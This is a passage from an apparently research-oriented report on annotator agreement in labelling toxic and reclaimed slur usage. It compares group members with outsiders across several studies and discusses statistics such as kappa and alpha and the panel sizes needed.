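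Two panels of three people could disagree on close to 27.5% of posts even if membership made no difference. Suppose half the posts are contested, with 40% of people in either group calling each one toxic, and the other half are clear, with 90% of people agreeing on each one. Two panels deciding by majority would then give different answers on about 46% of the contested posts and 5% of the clear ones, or about a quarter of all posts. If 40% of the clear posts are toxic, alpha for these invented data is 0.32, the same as Suvarna and colleagues report for posts about Black people and for those about Asian people.

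The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a group difference. If the disagreements were random, outsiders would be harsher than members about as often as they were milder. Suvarna and colleagues found that the ratings differed significantly, but their test treats each rating as independent, and the average annotator supplied about 50. A few unusually severe people could therefore produce more of the gap than the test allows for. The members were also an unusual sample, since nine in ten of the Jewish annotators were men and 97% of the Black annotators were Christian.

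Adding a conversation to the statements reduced disagreement between members and outsiders about those concerning Black and Asian people, but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more of the harm that members saw. The conversation also changed the labels on many individual statements, although the overall share labelled toxic was 40% with or without it. Annotators had first rated the statements without the conversation, so some may have stuck to their original answers.

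### Earlier comparisons

Google researchers had already run a comparison with far more ratings but fewer groups. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) selected 25,500 comments from a defunct commenting platform for news sites. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Each comment received five ratings from African American annotators, five from LGBTQ annotators, and five from annotators who were neither.

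The average differences were small. Outsiders' odds of labeling a comment an attack on someone's identity were 0.905 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ annotators gave that label to 10% of comments, outsiders would give it to about 9.1%. For toxicity, the ratio between outsiders and the LGBTQ pool was 0.957, and African American annotators did not differ significantly from outsiders. The widest gap was over threats, where outsiders' odds were 0.714 times those of African American annotators. African American annotators were slightly less likely than outsiders to label a comment an insult.

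Members and outsiders differed more on particular comments than these averages show. On about 12% of the comments, the mean toxicity rating from a pool of members differed from the outsiders' mean by at least one point on a four-point scale. Members were stricter on some of these comments and more lenient on others, so the differences largely cancelled out in the overall averages. About 71% of the comments with such gaps mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of those on which the pools' averages were identical. This fits the idea that membership matters most when a comment is about a group, but it may simply be that everyone disagrees more about comments that mention identity.

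The recruitment process probably narrowed the gaps. Applicants answered 50 screening questions about toxicity, read an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and needed at least 75% to qualify. The recruiting company then picked the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening, but all the annotators had shown that they could apply the same general idea of toxicity.

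A smaller study by Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, compared white and non-white annotators. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two groups rated tweets differently, especially tweets about police brutality, antiracist politics or empowering history. But a non-white annotator is not necessarily a member of the targeted group. A Korean American who rates a post about Black people is an outsider, and grouping such annotators with Black ones could hide or exaggerate a difference between members and outsiders.

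Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked about annotators' beliefs as well as their race. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. Black annotators gave those five an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59. Answers to a questionnaire about racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, predicted the ratings much better than race did. People who endorsed more of these beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive (correlation −0.51). By a rough conversion, race accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ratings and the questionnaire for about 26%.

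Five other posts were harmless remarks in African American English. Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to find these more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators for each post. Some of the posts in African American English contained the "-a" form of the n-word. Conservative annotators rated these as significantly more racist, but ratings of posts in the dialect again did not differ detectably by the annotators' race. With two Black annotators per post, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

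### Group averages and individual answers

A difference between two groups' averages reveals little about any one person in either group. Suppose that 60% of members and 40% of outsiders would call a certain post harmful. The two groups' majority votes would then differ. But two members picked at random would disagree with each other 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and a random member and a random outsider would disagree only slightly more often, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

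The variance of a yes-or-no label, which measures how widely answers spread, is the share of people who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. With equal numbers of members and outsiders, half of everyone calls the post harmful, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two groups split 60 to 40 in opposite directions, so the variance within each is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This means 96% of the variation lies within the groups and only 4% between them, even though the groups would vote for opposite labels.

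The psychologist Joel Martinez found a similar pattern in ratings of real tweets. In *Analytic Racecraft*, Martinez (2024) argues that comparing racial averages can make racial categories look more unified than they are. According to *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025), about 100 people from each of three groups (Black, Latino and white) rated how racist they found tweets about Donald Trump's border wall and his ban on travellers from several Muslim-majority countries. They rated every tweet three times, so Martinez could separate lasting disagreements from carelessness or changes of mind. White participants gave lower ratings on average, but people within each group disagreed with each other as much as people in the whole sample did. A second study with 301 participants gave the same result.

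Some of Martinez's participants were harsher than others, which a builder could correct by adjusting each person's scores. But participants also disagreed about which tweets were worse, and no adjustment for strictness can reconcile that. The tweets attacked immigrants, however, so Black participants were not necessarily members of the targeted group, and some participants may not have regarded the subject as racial.

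The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators to test whether group membership helps a program predict how individuals will label comments for toxicity. Their basic program learned each annotator's habits separately. A second version added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age bracket, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same shared components but assigned annotators to groups at random.

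Using the real groups did not significantly improve the program's score. For female annotators, it scored 62.23 out of 100 without gender, 62.25 with the annotators' real genders and 62.41 with the random groups. But the program had also been given other labels by the same people, about 22 per annotator before the researchers set some aside for testing. Gender could help only by adding information that those labels lacked. Builders recruiting strangers have no earlier labels from them, and might know only which group each person belongs to.

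*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels by 2,614 people, covering politeness, offensiveness, sentiment, intimacy and the safety of chatbot conversations. It trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict each person's ratings. For people whose earlier ratings were in the training data, identifying the rater to the model improved its predictions a lot, and including the rater's age, gender, race and education improved them a little. For people who weren't in the training data, these four facts gave almost no improvement over using the text alone.

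The small benefit for familiar annotators was misleading because it came mostly from people whose combination of traits nobody else shared. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to retrieve her labeling habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. The description brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

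Orlikowski and colleagues mention a different result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in which demographic information improved predictions and identifying individual annotators made them worse. Llama 3 8B may also have missed patterns that a stronger model would find. More importantly for slurs, neither of Orlikowski's studies matched annotators to posts about their own group. The earlier paper used a broad definition of toxicity, and Orlikowski and colleagues expected group membership to help more when the texts concern the annotators' groups. Their results are evidence against assuming that a gay annotator will rate all kinds of text in a typically gay way, but they don't show how much gay annotators differ from others when they read the f-word.

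Findings about gender depend on the material too. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (Biester and colleagues, 2022, cited by Orlikowski and colleagues) found no significant differences between men and women on four tasks. In earlier work on Wikipedia comments, women gave lower toxicity ratings than men. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, women rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, and Black annotators rated them as more offensive than white annotators did by about the same amount. None of these results concerns insults aimed at women. *ModelCitizens* does cover posts about women, and the women in that study were more lenient than the outsiders.

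### Where members are stricter and where they are more lenient

The comments that divided Goyal and colleagues' annotators most sharply suggest that members are sometimes stricter than outsiders and sometimes more lenient, so a builder could not use outsiders and correct their labels afterwards. The table shows how many of each pool's five ratings per comment were "toxic" or "very toxic".

| Comment | Members | Outsiders |
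|---|---|---|
| Points out that a news story omitted that "the killer was black and the victims were white" | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Complains that Republicans tolerate insults to Black people and object only to insults to white women | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Asks how a gay priest can sacrifice having a wife if he never wanted one | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

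The members are African Americans for the first two comments and LGBTQ people for the others. They objected to politely worded remarks that imply something bad about the group and accepted comments that complain about prejudice. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so the table shows what such disagreements can look like but not how common they are.

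Psychologists have also found that outsiders miss some hostility. *The Marley Hypothesis*, a study in *Psychological Science*, compared white students at a university in the American Midwest with Black students at two historically Black universities. The white students perceived less racism, both in single incidents and in society at large. They were also worse at telling true statements about the history of racism from false ones, and this gap statistically explained part of the difference in perception. If ignorance of history is the cause, outsiders could learn to see more of what members see. But the study measured knowledge and perception in the same survey, so it cannot rule out that people who notice racism are more inclined to read about its history.

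Outsiders are more likely than group members to see hostility in reclaimed slurs where there is none. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, discuss drag queens who trade insults, including anti-gay slurs, to build solidarity and to harden one another against abuse from outside. On Twitter, strangers who don't know the custom or the people can easily mistake these exchanges for harassment. Díaz and colleagues add that a newcomer to drag might make the same mistake. They base their argument on examples and earlier scholarship and did not count labels.

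In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders judged Toxigen's statements about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women more harshly than members did. This does not fit neatly with the idea that members are stricter about veiled hostility and more lenient about reclaimed speech, because Toxigen's statements were written to resemble implicit hate speech. Many of the statements were harmless remarks that mentioned a group, and outsiders may have reacted to the mention. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders overestimate harm because Americans have become especially sensitive about some of these groups. Their question may have encouraged this, since it asked how harmful a post was to the group. A gay annotator could consult his own reaction, while a straight one had to guess at other people's and might have called a doubtful post harmful to be safe.

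There is less evidence about slurs themselves. The closest to a direct comparison comes from the posts containing the n-word in Sap and colleagues' second study, where politics mattered more clearly than race. Dorn and colleagues and Chance and colleagues collected many more judgements about reclaimed uses, but only from members, so we can't tell from their data how outsiders would have judged the same uses. Outsiders would plausibly mark more reclaimed uses as harmful, but none of these studies measured the difference.

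Members can be stricter than outsiders on some posts and more lenient on others, so similar averages don't prove that outsiders can stand in for them. If members would change a tenth of a dataset's labels from harmless to harmful and another tenth from harmful to harmless, a fifth of the labels would change but the share of harmful posts would stay the same. Checking whether outsiders can stand in for members therefore requires a builder to compare the two groups post by post, with enough annotators in each to tell a real difference from chance.

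Suvarna and colleagues, who also trained classifiers on their data, conclude that members' labels should be the gold standard. The differences between members' and outsiders' labels can't establish that alone, because they don't show which group is right. But a dataset builder who thinks members have authority or know more can use the results as evidence that asking outsiders would produce a different dataset.

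Differences between members and outsiders are much weaker support for asking a single member than for asking several. In the example where 60% of members and 40% of outsiders call a post harmful, a randomly chosen outsider agrees with the majority of members 40% of the time. A randomly chosen member does so 60% of the time, but still gets the group's view wrong in the other 40%. One member may be an even poorer guide for reclaimed slurs, since Chance and colleagues found that members' agreement was only slightly higher than random labeling would produce.

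## How far members agree about reclaimed slurs

Two research teams have asked only members to label posts containing slurs that their communities have reclaimed. They report very different levels of agreement, but much of the difference comes from how they asked their questions and measured agreement. Dorn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80, which they call high, for posts that annotators were told to suppose a member had written. Chance and colleagues asked seven questions about each of three slurs, and no alpha exceeded 0.33. A simpler measure is how often two members give the same answer about the same post. When annotators supposed that a member had written it, two members gave the same answer 83% of the time in Dorn and colleagues' study and about 61% to 69% of the time in Chance and colleagues', depending on the slur.

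### QueerReclaimLex

Dorn and colleagues built their dataset, QueerReclaimLex, from 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. They looked for tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rated as highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a slot, which gave them 109 templates. They filled each slot with eight words in turn, including "queer", "sissy", "femboy", the f-word and a slur for lesbians, to make 872 posts. Because they left out tweets that looked derogatory, their agreement figures do not measure how well members can tell derogatory uses from friendly ones in an ordinary mix of posts.

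Six transgender and non-binary annotators labelled the posts. Two of them judged each post, and the pairs varied, so five or six people saw some version of every template. Each annotator scored a post twice, once as if a member of the group had written it and once as if an outsider had. They gave it 1 if it was harmful, 0 if it was not and 0.5 if they were uncertain.

Four of the six annotators answered an optional demographic survey. All four were between 25 and 34 and identified with the word "queer", but only two identified with the f-word, two with the slur for lesbians and one with a slur for transgender people. Dorn and colleagues count people as members only if the slur refers to them, so the annotators were probably outsiders for some of the eight slurs.

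The annotators labelled 15.5% of posts harmful when the supposed author was a member of the targeted group and 82.4% when the supposed author was an outsider. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which were much stricter about outsiders. The choice of slur mattered much less, explaining at most 5% of the variation in the labels. The annotators were mostly reacting to the sentence around the slur, so the 872 posts are effectively closer to 109 separate tests.

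Two annotators with a background in computational linguistics also recorded how each post used the slur. Posts by members were more likely to count as harmful if they applied the slur to somebody else or to a group, or used it sarcastically. No post by a member counted as harmful if it recalled someone using the slur. Posts by outsiders were less likely to count as harmful if they recalled, quoted, discussed or objected to the slur, or talked about identity. But the annotators were often unsure about these uses, answering "uncertain" 221 times for posts by outsiders and 82 times for posts by members.

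### Why the reported kappas are too high

The annotators agreed on 83% of posts when the author was a member and on 69.5% when the author was an outsider. Dorn and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 and 0.60 for these two conditions, but both figures are too high to be ordinary kappas. Two annotators who use three possible answers equally often will match by chance on a third of the posts, and any other shared mix of answers makes chance matches more common. The highest possible kappa is therefore about (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.75 for 83% agreement and about 0.54 for 69.5%. If the two annotators used the answers at different rates, the first limit would still be about 0.75 and the second would rise only to 0.57.

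The actual answers were very unevenly split, which lowers kappa further. If 15.5% of the individual labels for posts by members were "harmful", 8.5% "uncertain" and 76% "not harmful", chance agreement would be about 0.61, and kappa would be (0.83 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or roughly 0.57. For posts by outsiders, an ordinary kappa might even be close to zero. If 82.4% of the labels for those posts were "harmful", two annotators would both choose "harmful" by chance on 0.824 × 0.824 = 68% of posts, and they agreed on only 69.5%. These are rough estimates because the published percentages describe posts, not individual labels.

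Dorn and colleagues may have used a weighted kappa, which treats "harmful" against "uncertain" as a smaller disagreement than "harmful" against "not harmful". One common version counts the smaller disagreement a quarter as much. If every disagreement about members' posts was the smaller kind, the mix of labels in the last paragraph would give a weighted kappa of about 0.85. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 posts, a tenth of the dataset, because one annotator had called them harmful and the other harmless. A weighted kappa calculated after that removal could easily be 0.80. This is a guess, because they do not state which kappa they used or when they calculated it.

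Dorn and colleagues removed the 88 posts that received opposite answers because they wanted reliable labels for testing classifiers, and such posts have no obvious correct label. But those posts are the study's clearest evidence that members disagree. Anyone who uses only the remaining posts will overestimate how much the six annotators agreed.

### Six to nine members for every post

Chance and colleagues collected about 12,000 posts from X and added examples from three existing datasets of hateful or toxic text. They chose 100 posts for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, including some that Detoxify rated highly toxic and some it rated not toxic. Unlike Dorn and colleagues, they kept plainly hostile posts, such as one that tells somebody to shut up and calls them the f-word.

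Chance and colleagues hoped for 15 annotators per slur and advertised through the researcher networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Annotators had to belong to a community that had reclaimed the word, but they did not have to use it themselves. Five people who filled in the sign-up survey declined the labelling task, eight more dropped out when invited to start, and another 20 did not finish. Each person who finished received a $45 gift card. The paper's account of recruitment gives nine annotators for the f-word and six for the b-word, but its counts of answers show the reverse, with 900 answers to each question about the b-word and 600 for each of the other two slurs, including blanks.

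The study lost 61% of its volunteers between the survey and the end of the task. If the people who found the posts most upsetting were the most likely to leave, the annotators who stayed would be more tolerant than the volunteers as a whole.

Annotators answered questions about reclamation, derogation and reporting. They also said whom the slur was aimed at and what kind of use it was, such as a quotation or sarcasm, and could name a second kind. The table gives alpha for each question.

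| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target of the slur | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Kind of use | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Second kind of use (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Report if a member wrote it | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report if an outsider wrote it | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

In all three panels, members agreed more about whether a use was derogatory than about whether to report the post. This supports the decision to ask the two questions separately.

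Chance and colleagues also published the number of "yes" and "no" answers, so we can use the alpha of 0.17 to estimate how often two members agreed. For example, 171 of the 594 answers about reporting members' uses of the f-word were "yes". Two answers drawn at random from that pool would differ 41% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 means that two answers about the same post differed 17% less often than that, or about 34% of the time, so two members agreed on about 66% of posts.

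| | "Report" answers | Two members agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-word, member as author | 29% | 66% | 0.17 |
| f-word, outsider as author | 56% | 63% | 0.24 |
| b-word, member as author | 41% | 61% | 0.20 |
| b-word, outsider as author | 56% | 63% | 0.25 |
| n-word, member as author | 24% | 69% | 0.17 |
| n-word, outsider as author | 54% | 47% | −0.06 |

For the f-word, members agreed slightly more often about posts by members than about posts by outsiders, but alpha was lower for members' posts. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which was more likely for members' posts because most answers about them were "no".

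### The n-word from an outsider

When asked whether the platform should report outsiders who use the n-word, Black annotators were split nearly evenly, answering "yes" 325 times and "no" 273 times. Alpha for these uses was −0.06. Alpha can be this low when nearly everyone gives the same answer to every post, but the near-even split rules out that explanation here.

Two annotators judging the same post disagreed about 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The highest possible rate for a panel of six is 60%, when it splits three to three. For the average to be 53%, the panel must have split four to two or three to three on at least seven in ten posts.

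Annotators with different general rules could produce this pattern. Suppose three of them wanted every outsider's use of the n-word reported and the other three wanted none reported. Each person would be consistent, but every post would split three to three, and alpha would be about −0.20. The six annotators were probably not so rigid, and with only 100 posts an alpha of −0.06 is hard to tell from zero. But if some of them were applying a rule about the word and others were judging each post on its content, showing them more context would not make them agree until they had settled whether an outsider may ever use the word.

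Chance and colleagues also looked at when an annotator's decision about whether to report a post changed depending on who had supposedly written it. They estimated that, for the n-word, the decision was 56 percentage points more likely to change when the post quoted the slur than when it discussed identity, but they warn that they had too few posts for their estimates to be statistically significant. The difference suggests that some Black annotators did not excuse an outsider for merely quoting the word, much as Anderson and Lepore's theory would predict. Dorn and colleagues' annotators, who judged other slurs, were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted them.

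### Why the two studies differ

Much of the gap between 0.80 and 0.17 comes from the choice of statistic. On the assumptions above, an ordinary kappa for Dorn and colleagues would be closer to 0.57. But their annotators still agreed more often than Chance and colleagues' did, even though they chose among three answers instead of two, which usually makes agreement harder.

Dorn and colleagues probably found higher agreement partly because they gave their annotators a written definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues asked theirs to consult their own reactions. People who apply the same definition will agree more, so the higher figure partly measures how consistently they can follow it. A written definition is the better choice for a builder who wants labels that match a policy, but it reveals less about what members think of a post, because the researchers have already decided most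 of what counts as harmful.

The posts also differed. Those in QueerReclaimLex came from non-binary Twitter users, and the annotators were transgender and non-binary people who would recognise many of the references. Chance and colleagues drew on a much wider range of writers, and one of their posts containing the n-word is partly in Swahili. But they also included open insults, which should be easy to agree about, so their posts may not have been harder overall.

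The more annotators a panel has, the less often all of them are likely to agree. If each member independently gives the more common answer 80% of the time, two members will agree on 68% of posts, all six members of a panel on 26%, and all nine on 13%. Dorn and colleagues' raw agreement is between pairs of annotators, so comparing it directly with the share of posts on which Chance and colleagues' whole panels agreed would be misleading.

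Dorn and colleagues conclude that members find it less controversial to judge posts by other members than posts by outsiders. Chance and colleagues' average alpha is consistent with this, at 0.18 for posts by members and 0.15 for posts by outsiders, but the difference comes entirely from the n-word. For the f-word and the b-word, alpha is higher when the author is an outsider.

### Pride, fellowship or neither

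Members agreed especially little about the type of reclamation. Everyone chose the same answer from "pride", "insular" and "neither" on only 3% to 7% of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither". No post had a whole panel agreeing on "pride" or on "insular".

The distinction between "pride" and "insular" reclamation may be part of the problem, because whether a writer presents the word as an acceptable name for the group depends on the word's standing as well as on what the post says. The instructions gave the n-word as an example of insular reclamation, yet 89 of the 439 answers that called its use reclaimed chose "pride". Two annotators could agree that a post was friendly and that the writer was glad to be Black, but still choose different labels. Some annotators told Chance and colleagues that they could not easily tell the types apart, or that they could not imagine a member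 of the group using the word in a reclaimed way in the post.

The counts suggest that annotators understood the categories differently. "Insular" made up 58% of the answers for the n-word, but all six annotators never chose it for the same post. If each had chosen it at random 58% of the time, they would all have chosen it on about four posts in 100. At least one annotator probably used the label rarely or reserved it for a narrower set of posts.

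If pride and insular reclamation count as one answer, the share of posts with full agreement rises to between 11% and 13%. For the f-word, this is more than chance would produce, since random answers in the same proportions would give full agreement on about 3% of posts. For the n-word, it is not, because 73% of answers were "reclaimed" of either type, and random answers would give full agreement among all six people on about 15% of posts. Alpha for the merged answer is 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The Black annotators mostly answered that members could use the n-word in a reclaimed way, but they did not agree on which posts were exceptions.

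### Sorting uses into kinds

Both teams asked annotators to describe how a post used the slur. They adapted their categories from Kurrek and colleagues, who had divided slur uses on Reddit into four groups and twelve types.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Attribution | "he's an ugly [f-word] with greasy hair" |
| | Community focus | "lol don't be a [f-word]" |
| | Stand-alone | The slur as the whole comment |
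| | Sexualization | A slur in a remark about sex |
| | Self-deprecation | "i look like a [f-word]" |
| Appropriative | Reclamation | A call to march under the slur as "OUR" word |
| Neither derogatory nor appropriative | Counter-speech | "[slur] is a slur please don't use it" |
| | Direct quotation | A line of dialogue containing the slur |
| | Discussion | How freely people used the f-word in the 1970s |
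| | Recollection | Being called the f-word nearly every day |
| | Sarcasm | Pretending that the f-word has stopped being a slur |
| Homonym | Homonym | A car's transmission |

Kurrek and colleagues labelled about 59% of comments with the f-word as derogatory, compared with about 38% of those with the n-word. If a comment contained several slurs, they labelled it by the most derogatory use. The group members in Chance and colleagues' study also called the f-word derogatory more often, in 57% of their answers compared with 46% for the n-word. Both teams chose their posts deliberately, so these shares do not show how people use the words in general.

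Some of these categories already contain a judgement about harm, although they look more factual than a direct question about it. Kurrek and colleagues count sexual remarks and jokes at one's own expense as derogatory. Dorn and colleagues widened the sexual category to include remarks that demean nobody, and their annotators never labelled a use in that category harmful when a member had written it. A gay man's flirtatious joke could therefore be labelled derogatory in one dataset and harmless in the other, even if every annotator understood it the same way.

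The members in Chance and colleagues' study also disagreed about the categories, with alphas from −0.03 to 0.22. One tweet containing the b-word said that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade* and another thought it was nonsense, so they described the use in opposite ways. Several annotators pointed out that some posts used the f-word in its British slang sense, to mean cigarettes. A link to the original conversation might correct the mistakes of readers who miss a reference or don't recognize the dialect.

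Agreement can be much higher when researchers ask only what a word means. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of queer slang they are building from Reddit posts, podcasts and subtitles. It covers 695 terms, many of which, like "mother" and "read", also have everyday meanings. Three of the researchers rated 25 examples from 1 to 5 for how well the word fitted its slang sense, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.877.

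The paper's abstract gives an average alpha of 0.746, but that figure appears to include OpenAI's model o3-mini as an annotator. The model entirely failed to recognise "anticistamines", a word transgender people use for hormone treatment as a pun on "antihistamines", and alpha for that word was −0.833. Veloso and colleagues therefore want to use models only to filter examples before people check them.

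The agreement score of 0.877 is good for three colleagues, but it comes from very few examples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 0.96. It also concerns an easier question, since annotators can agree that a post uses "mother" as a compliment to a drag performer without agreeing on whether an outsider should write it. Veloso and colleagues plan to label separately whether a post is harmful and whether its author belongs to the community, and to ask a wider group of queer annotators to check a sample.

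### What annotators said in interviews

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of their annotators, two about the n-word, two about the b-word and three about the f-word. The interviewees can explain how members come to give different answers, but seven people are too few to show how common any view is.

One explanation is that annotators interpret "member" differently. When told to suppose that a member had written the post, the trans interviewee who did not regard the f-word as theirs to reclaim may have pictured a gay man, while others may have pictured anyone who is LGBTQIA+. Two annotators could then answer differently about a trans writer's post even if they agreed on who may use the word. A builder could avoid this by naming the supposed author's identity instead of writing "member".

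Annotators had also learned the words in different places. All three people who discussed the f-word knew similar slurs in their native languages. One found the English word more "chic" than those slurs, which carried associations of class and caste. This person thought the harm came from a speaker's contempt, which "any word really" could express. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs, including the f-word, more often than the n-word. The two people who discussed the b-word had mostly heard it as an insult to women when they were young, and came across friendly uses later, at college and on social media. They thought younger speakers were more likely to use it that way.

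People's views also change. Both interviewees who discussed the n-word had changed their minds about its use after learning more of its history and joining different communities, and both had concluded that only members should use it. They might have labelled the posts differently a few years earlier. One of them heard more malice in the "-er" form than in the "-a" form, and observed that a member can use the word to look down on another member, for example over class.

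Some interviewees did not regard their own judgement as decisive. One was unsure whether some lines about women of colour, written deadpan and without context, were "nothing or hate speech". Another, who discussed the f-word, wondered how far to trust one person's statement that a post was harmful, and whether removing it would hurt the people who used the word among themselves. This doubt is lost when annotators must answer "yes" or "no". Chance and colleagues told annotators to choose an answer even if they were unsure and to leave a blank only if they could not choose, so some of the disagreement in their data probably comes from annotators who were nearly undecided.

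### Surveys of reclaimed words

Surveys can reach more people than a labelling project, but their questions are about words in general instead of individual posts. In *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) surveyed 279 people, of whom 132 were LGBT+, 136 were not, and 11 gave answers about their identity that the researchers could not classify. Respondents read ten sentences containing Italian anti-LGBT+ slurs, then said who could legitimately use such words in a reclaimed way. They could tick any number of options, including LGBT+ people, activists, friends, relatives, artists, "anyone" and "no one".

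Only nine of the 132 LGBT+ respondents, about 7%, ruled out reclaimed use altogether, and 78% had used such words themselves, compared with about 32% of the other respondents. Ninety-eight of the LGBT+ respondents ticked several options, and all of them accepted reclaimed uses within some circle of LGBT+ people and those close to them. Nineteen of the 98 would also allow the words in entertainment, art or literature. Disagreement was sharper among the remaining 34, about a quarter, who gave a single answer. Of these, 47% would allow only LGBT+ people to use the words, 26.5% would allow anyone and 26.5% would allow no one.

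The LGBT+ respondents broadly accepted reclamation and disagreed mainly about how far permission to use the words extends beyond the group. One condition raised in their comments was that only LGBT+ people who accept themselves and do not turn their own shame on others may use the words. Another was that the words be used only in private or with people the speaker has discussed it with. Some respondents accepted a film character using a slur but did not think this gave the film's writer permission to use it.

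When a study asks annotators to suppose that "an outsider" wrote a post, one annotator may picture a stranger and another a straight friend who goes to Pride marches every year. Many of Marra and colleagues' respondents would treat those two writers differently. This ambiguity may be one reason why Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed less about posts by outsiders.

The Italian sample is not representative, because Marra and colleagues recruited respondents through their own academic and personal networks, and about 80% of the LGBT+ respondents were between 25 and 44. Older people in the survey were less likely to have heard reclaimed uses, so a sample with more older members might have been less accepting.

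Edmondson (2022), in *Word norms and measures of linguistic reclamation for LGBTQ+ slurs*, collected ratings of 41 British English slurs from 155 people. He asked respondents to list slurs and, from the 160 expressions they gave, kept those that at least five people had named. The raters scored each word for qualities such as how familiar, shocking and offensive it was. They also said how often they used it positively about themselves or others, and how often they heard other people do so.

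Slurs that people reported using more positively also tended to be rated less offensive. Edmondson points out that friendly use may make a word less offensive, or people may only reclaim words that have already become milder.

Of the 155 raters, 69 were heterosexual, so Edmondson could compare members with outsiders. Where the two groups differed, heterosexual raters nearly always found the slurs more offensive and reported less positive use. That fits the suspicion that outsiders would label more reclaimed uses as harmful, though ratings of a word on its own are weak evidence of how people would label a post. Women also generally found the slurs more offensive than men did, but women and men did not differ on several slurs aimed at lesbians. Edmondson made 1,722 comparisons by age, gender and sexuality, and 378 were statistically significant. About 86 would be expected by chance at the usual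 5% level, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any single word.

One slur for transgender people was an exception. Raters who were not heterosexual found it more offensive than heterosexual raters did, and people under 30 found it more offensive than older people did, although they had learned it at an earlier age. A builder therefore can't assume that younger LGBTQ+ people are relaxed about all slurs. But only 15 of the 155 raters were not cisgender, so these ratings mostly reflect what cisgender people think of a slur aimed at transgender people.

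## How many members are needed for each label

Members disagree so often that one member's label is a poor guide to what the group thinks. How many members a builder needs to ask depends on what the answers are for. A handful of people can show that a group is divided. Measuring how divided it is over one post takes about a hundred people. Choosing a gold label may take three people or several hundred, depending on how evenly members are split.

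### Finding the range of views

Chance and colleagues defend their panels of six or nine by arguing that a few people are enough when an annotation task is narrow and clearly specified. But the review they cite, Monique Hennink and Bonnie Kaiser's *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), covers interviews and focus groups. In the studies reviewed, researchers working with real data usually reached saturation, the point at which further interviews raise nothing new, after 9 to 17 interviews.

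Hennink and Kaiser warn that this range applies to certain kinds of study. Eighteen of the 22 datasets they compared came from homogeneous populations, such as people with the same disease. Researchers studying water problems in four countries needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes the countries shared. In a study of HIV care, nine interviews turned up 91% of the issues, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand them fully. Chance and colleagues argue that the communities they studied are not homogeneous. If so, six people are too few even by the standards of the review they cite.

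Another difference between interviews and labelling is that an interviewee can give a reason the researcher never thought of. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, and two annotators may be enough to produce both. Asking more people the same question doesn't reveal the reasons behind their answers.

A small panel can easily miss a view that few members hold. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (2017), van Rijnsoever simulated the search for every view in a population and found that the sample size needed depends more on how likely each view is to come up than on how many views there are. If a share q of members hold a view, a random panel of n people will miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. About 7% of the LGBT+ respondents in Marra and colleagues' Italian survey ruled out reclaimed use altogether. A random panel of six from that population would miss this view about 65% of the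 time, and a builder would need 42 people to be 95% sure of including someone who holds it.

Six people are enough, however, to show that members do not all agree, which was the main aim of Chance and colleagues. Their panels split on nearly nine posts in ten over whether a use was reclaimed, and even a few clear splits would refute a claim of unanimity. They say they were not trying to recruit a representative sample. Their claim about small samples holds for showing disagreement, but it does not justify a builder treating six people's votes as the community's verdict. The guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that qualitative research does not aim to estimate figures for a population.

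### Estimating the share who object

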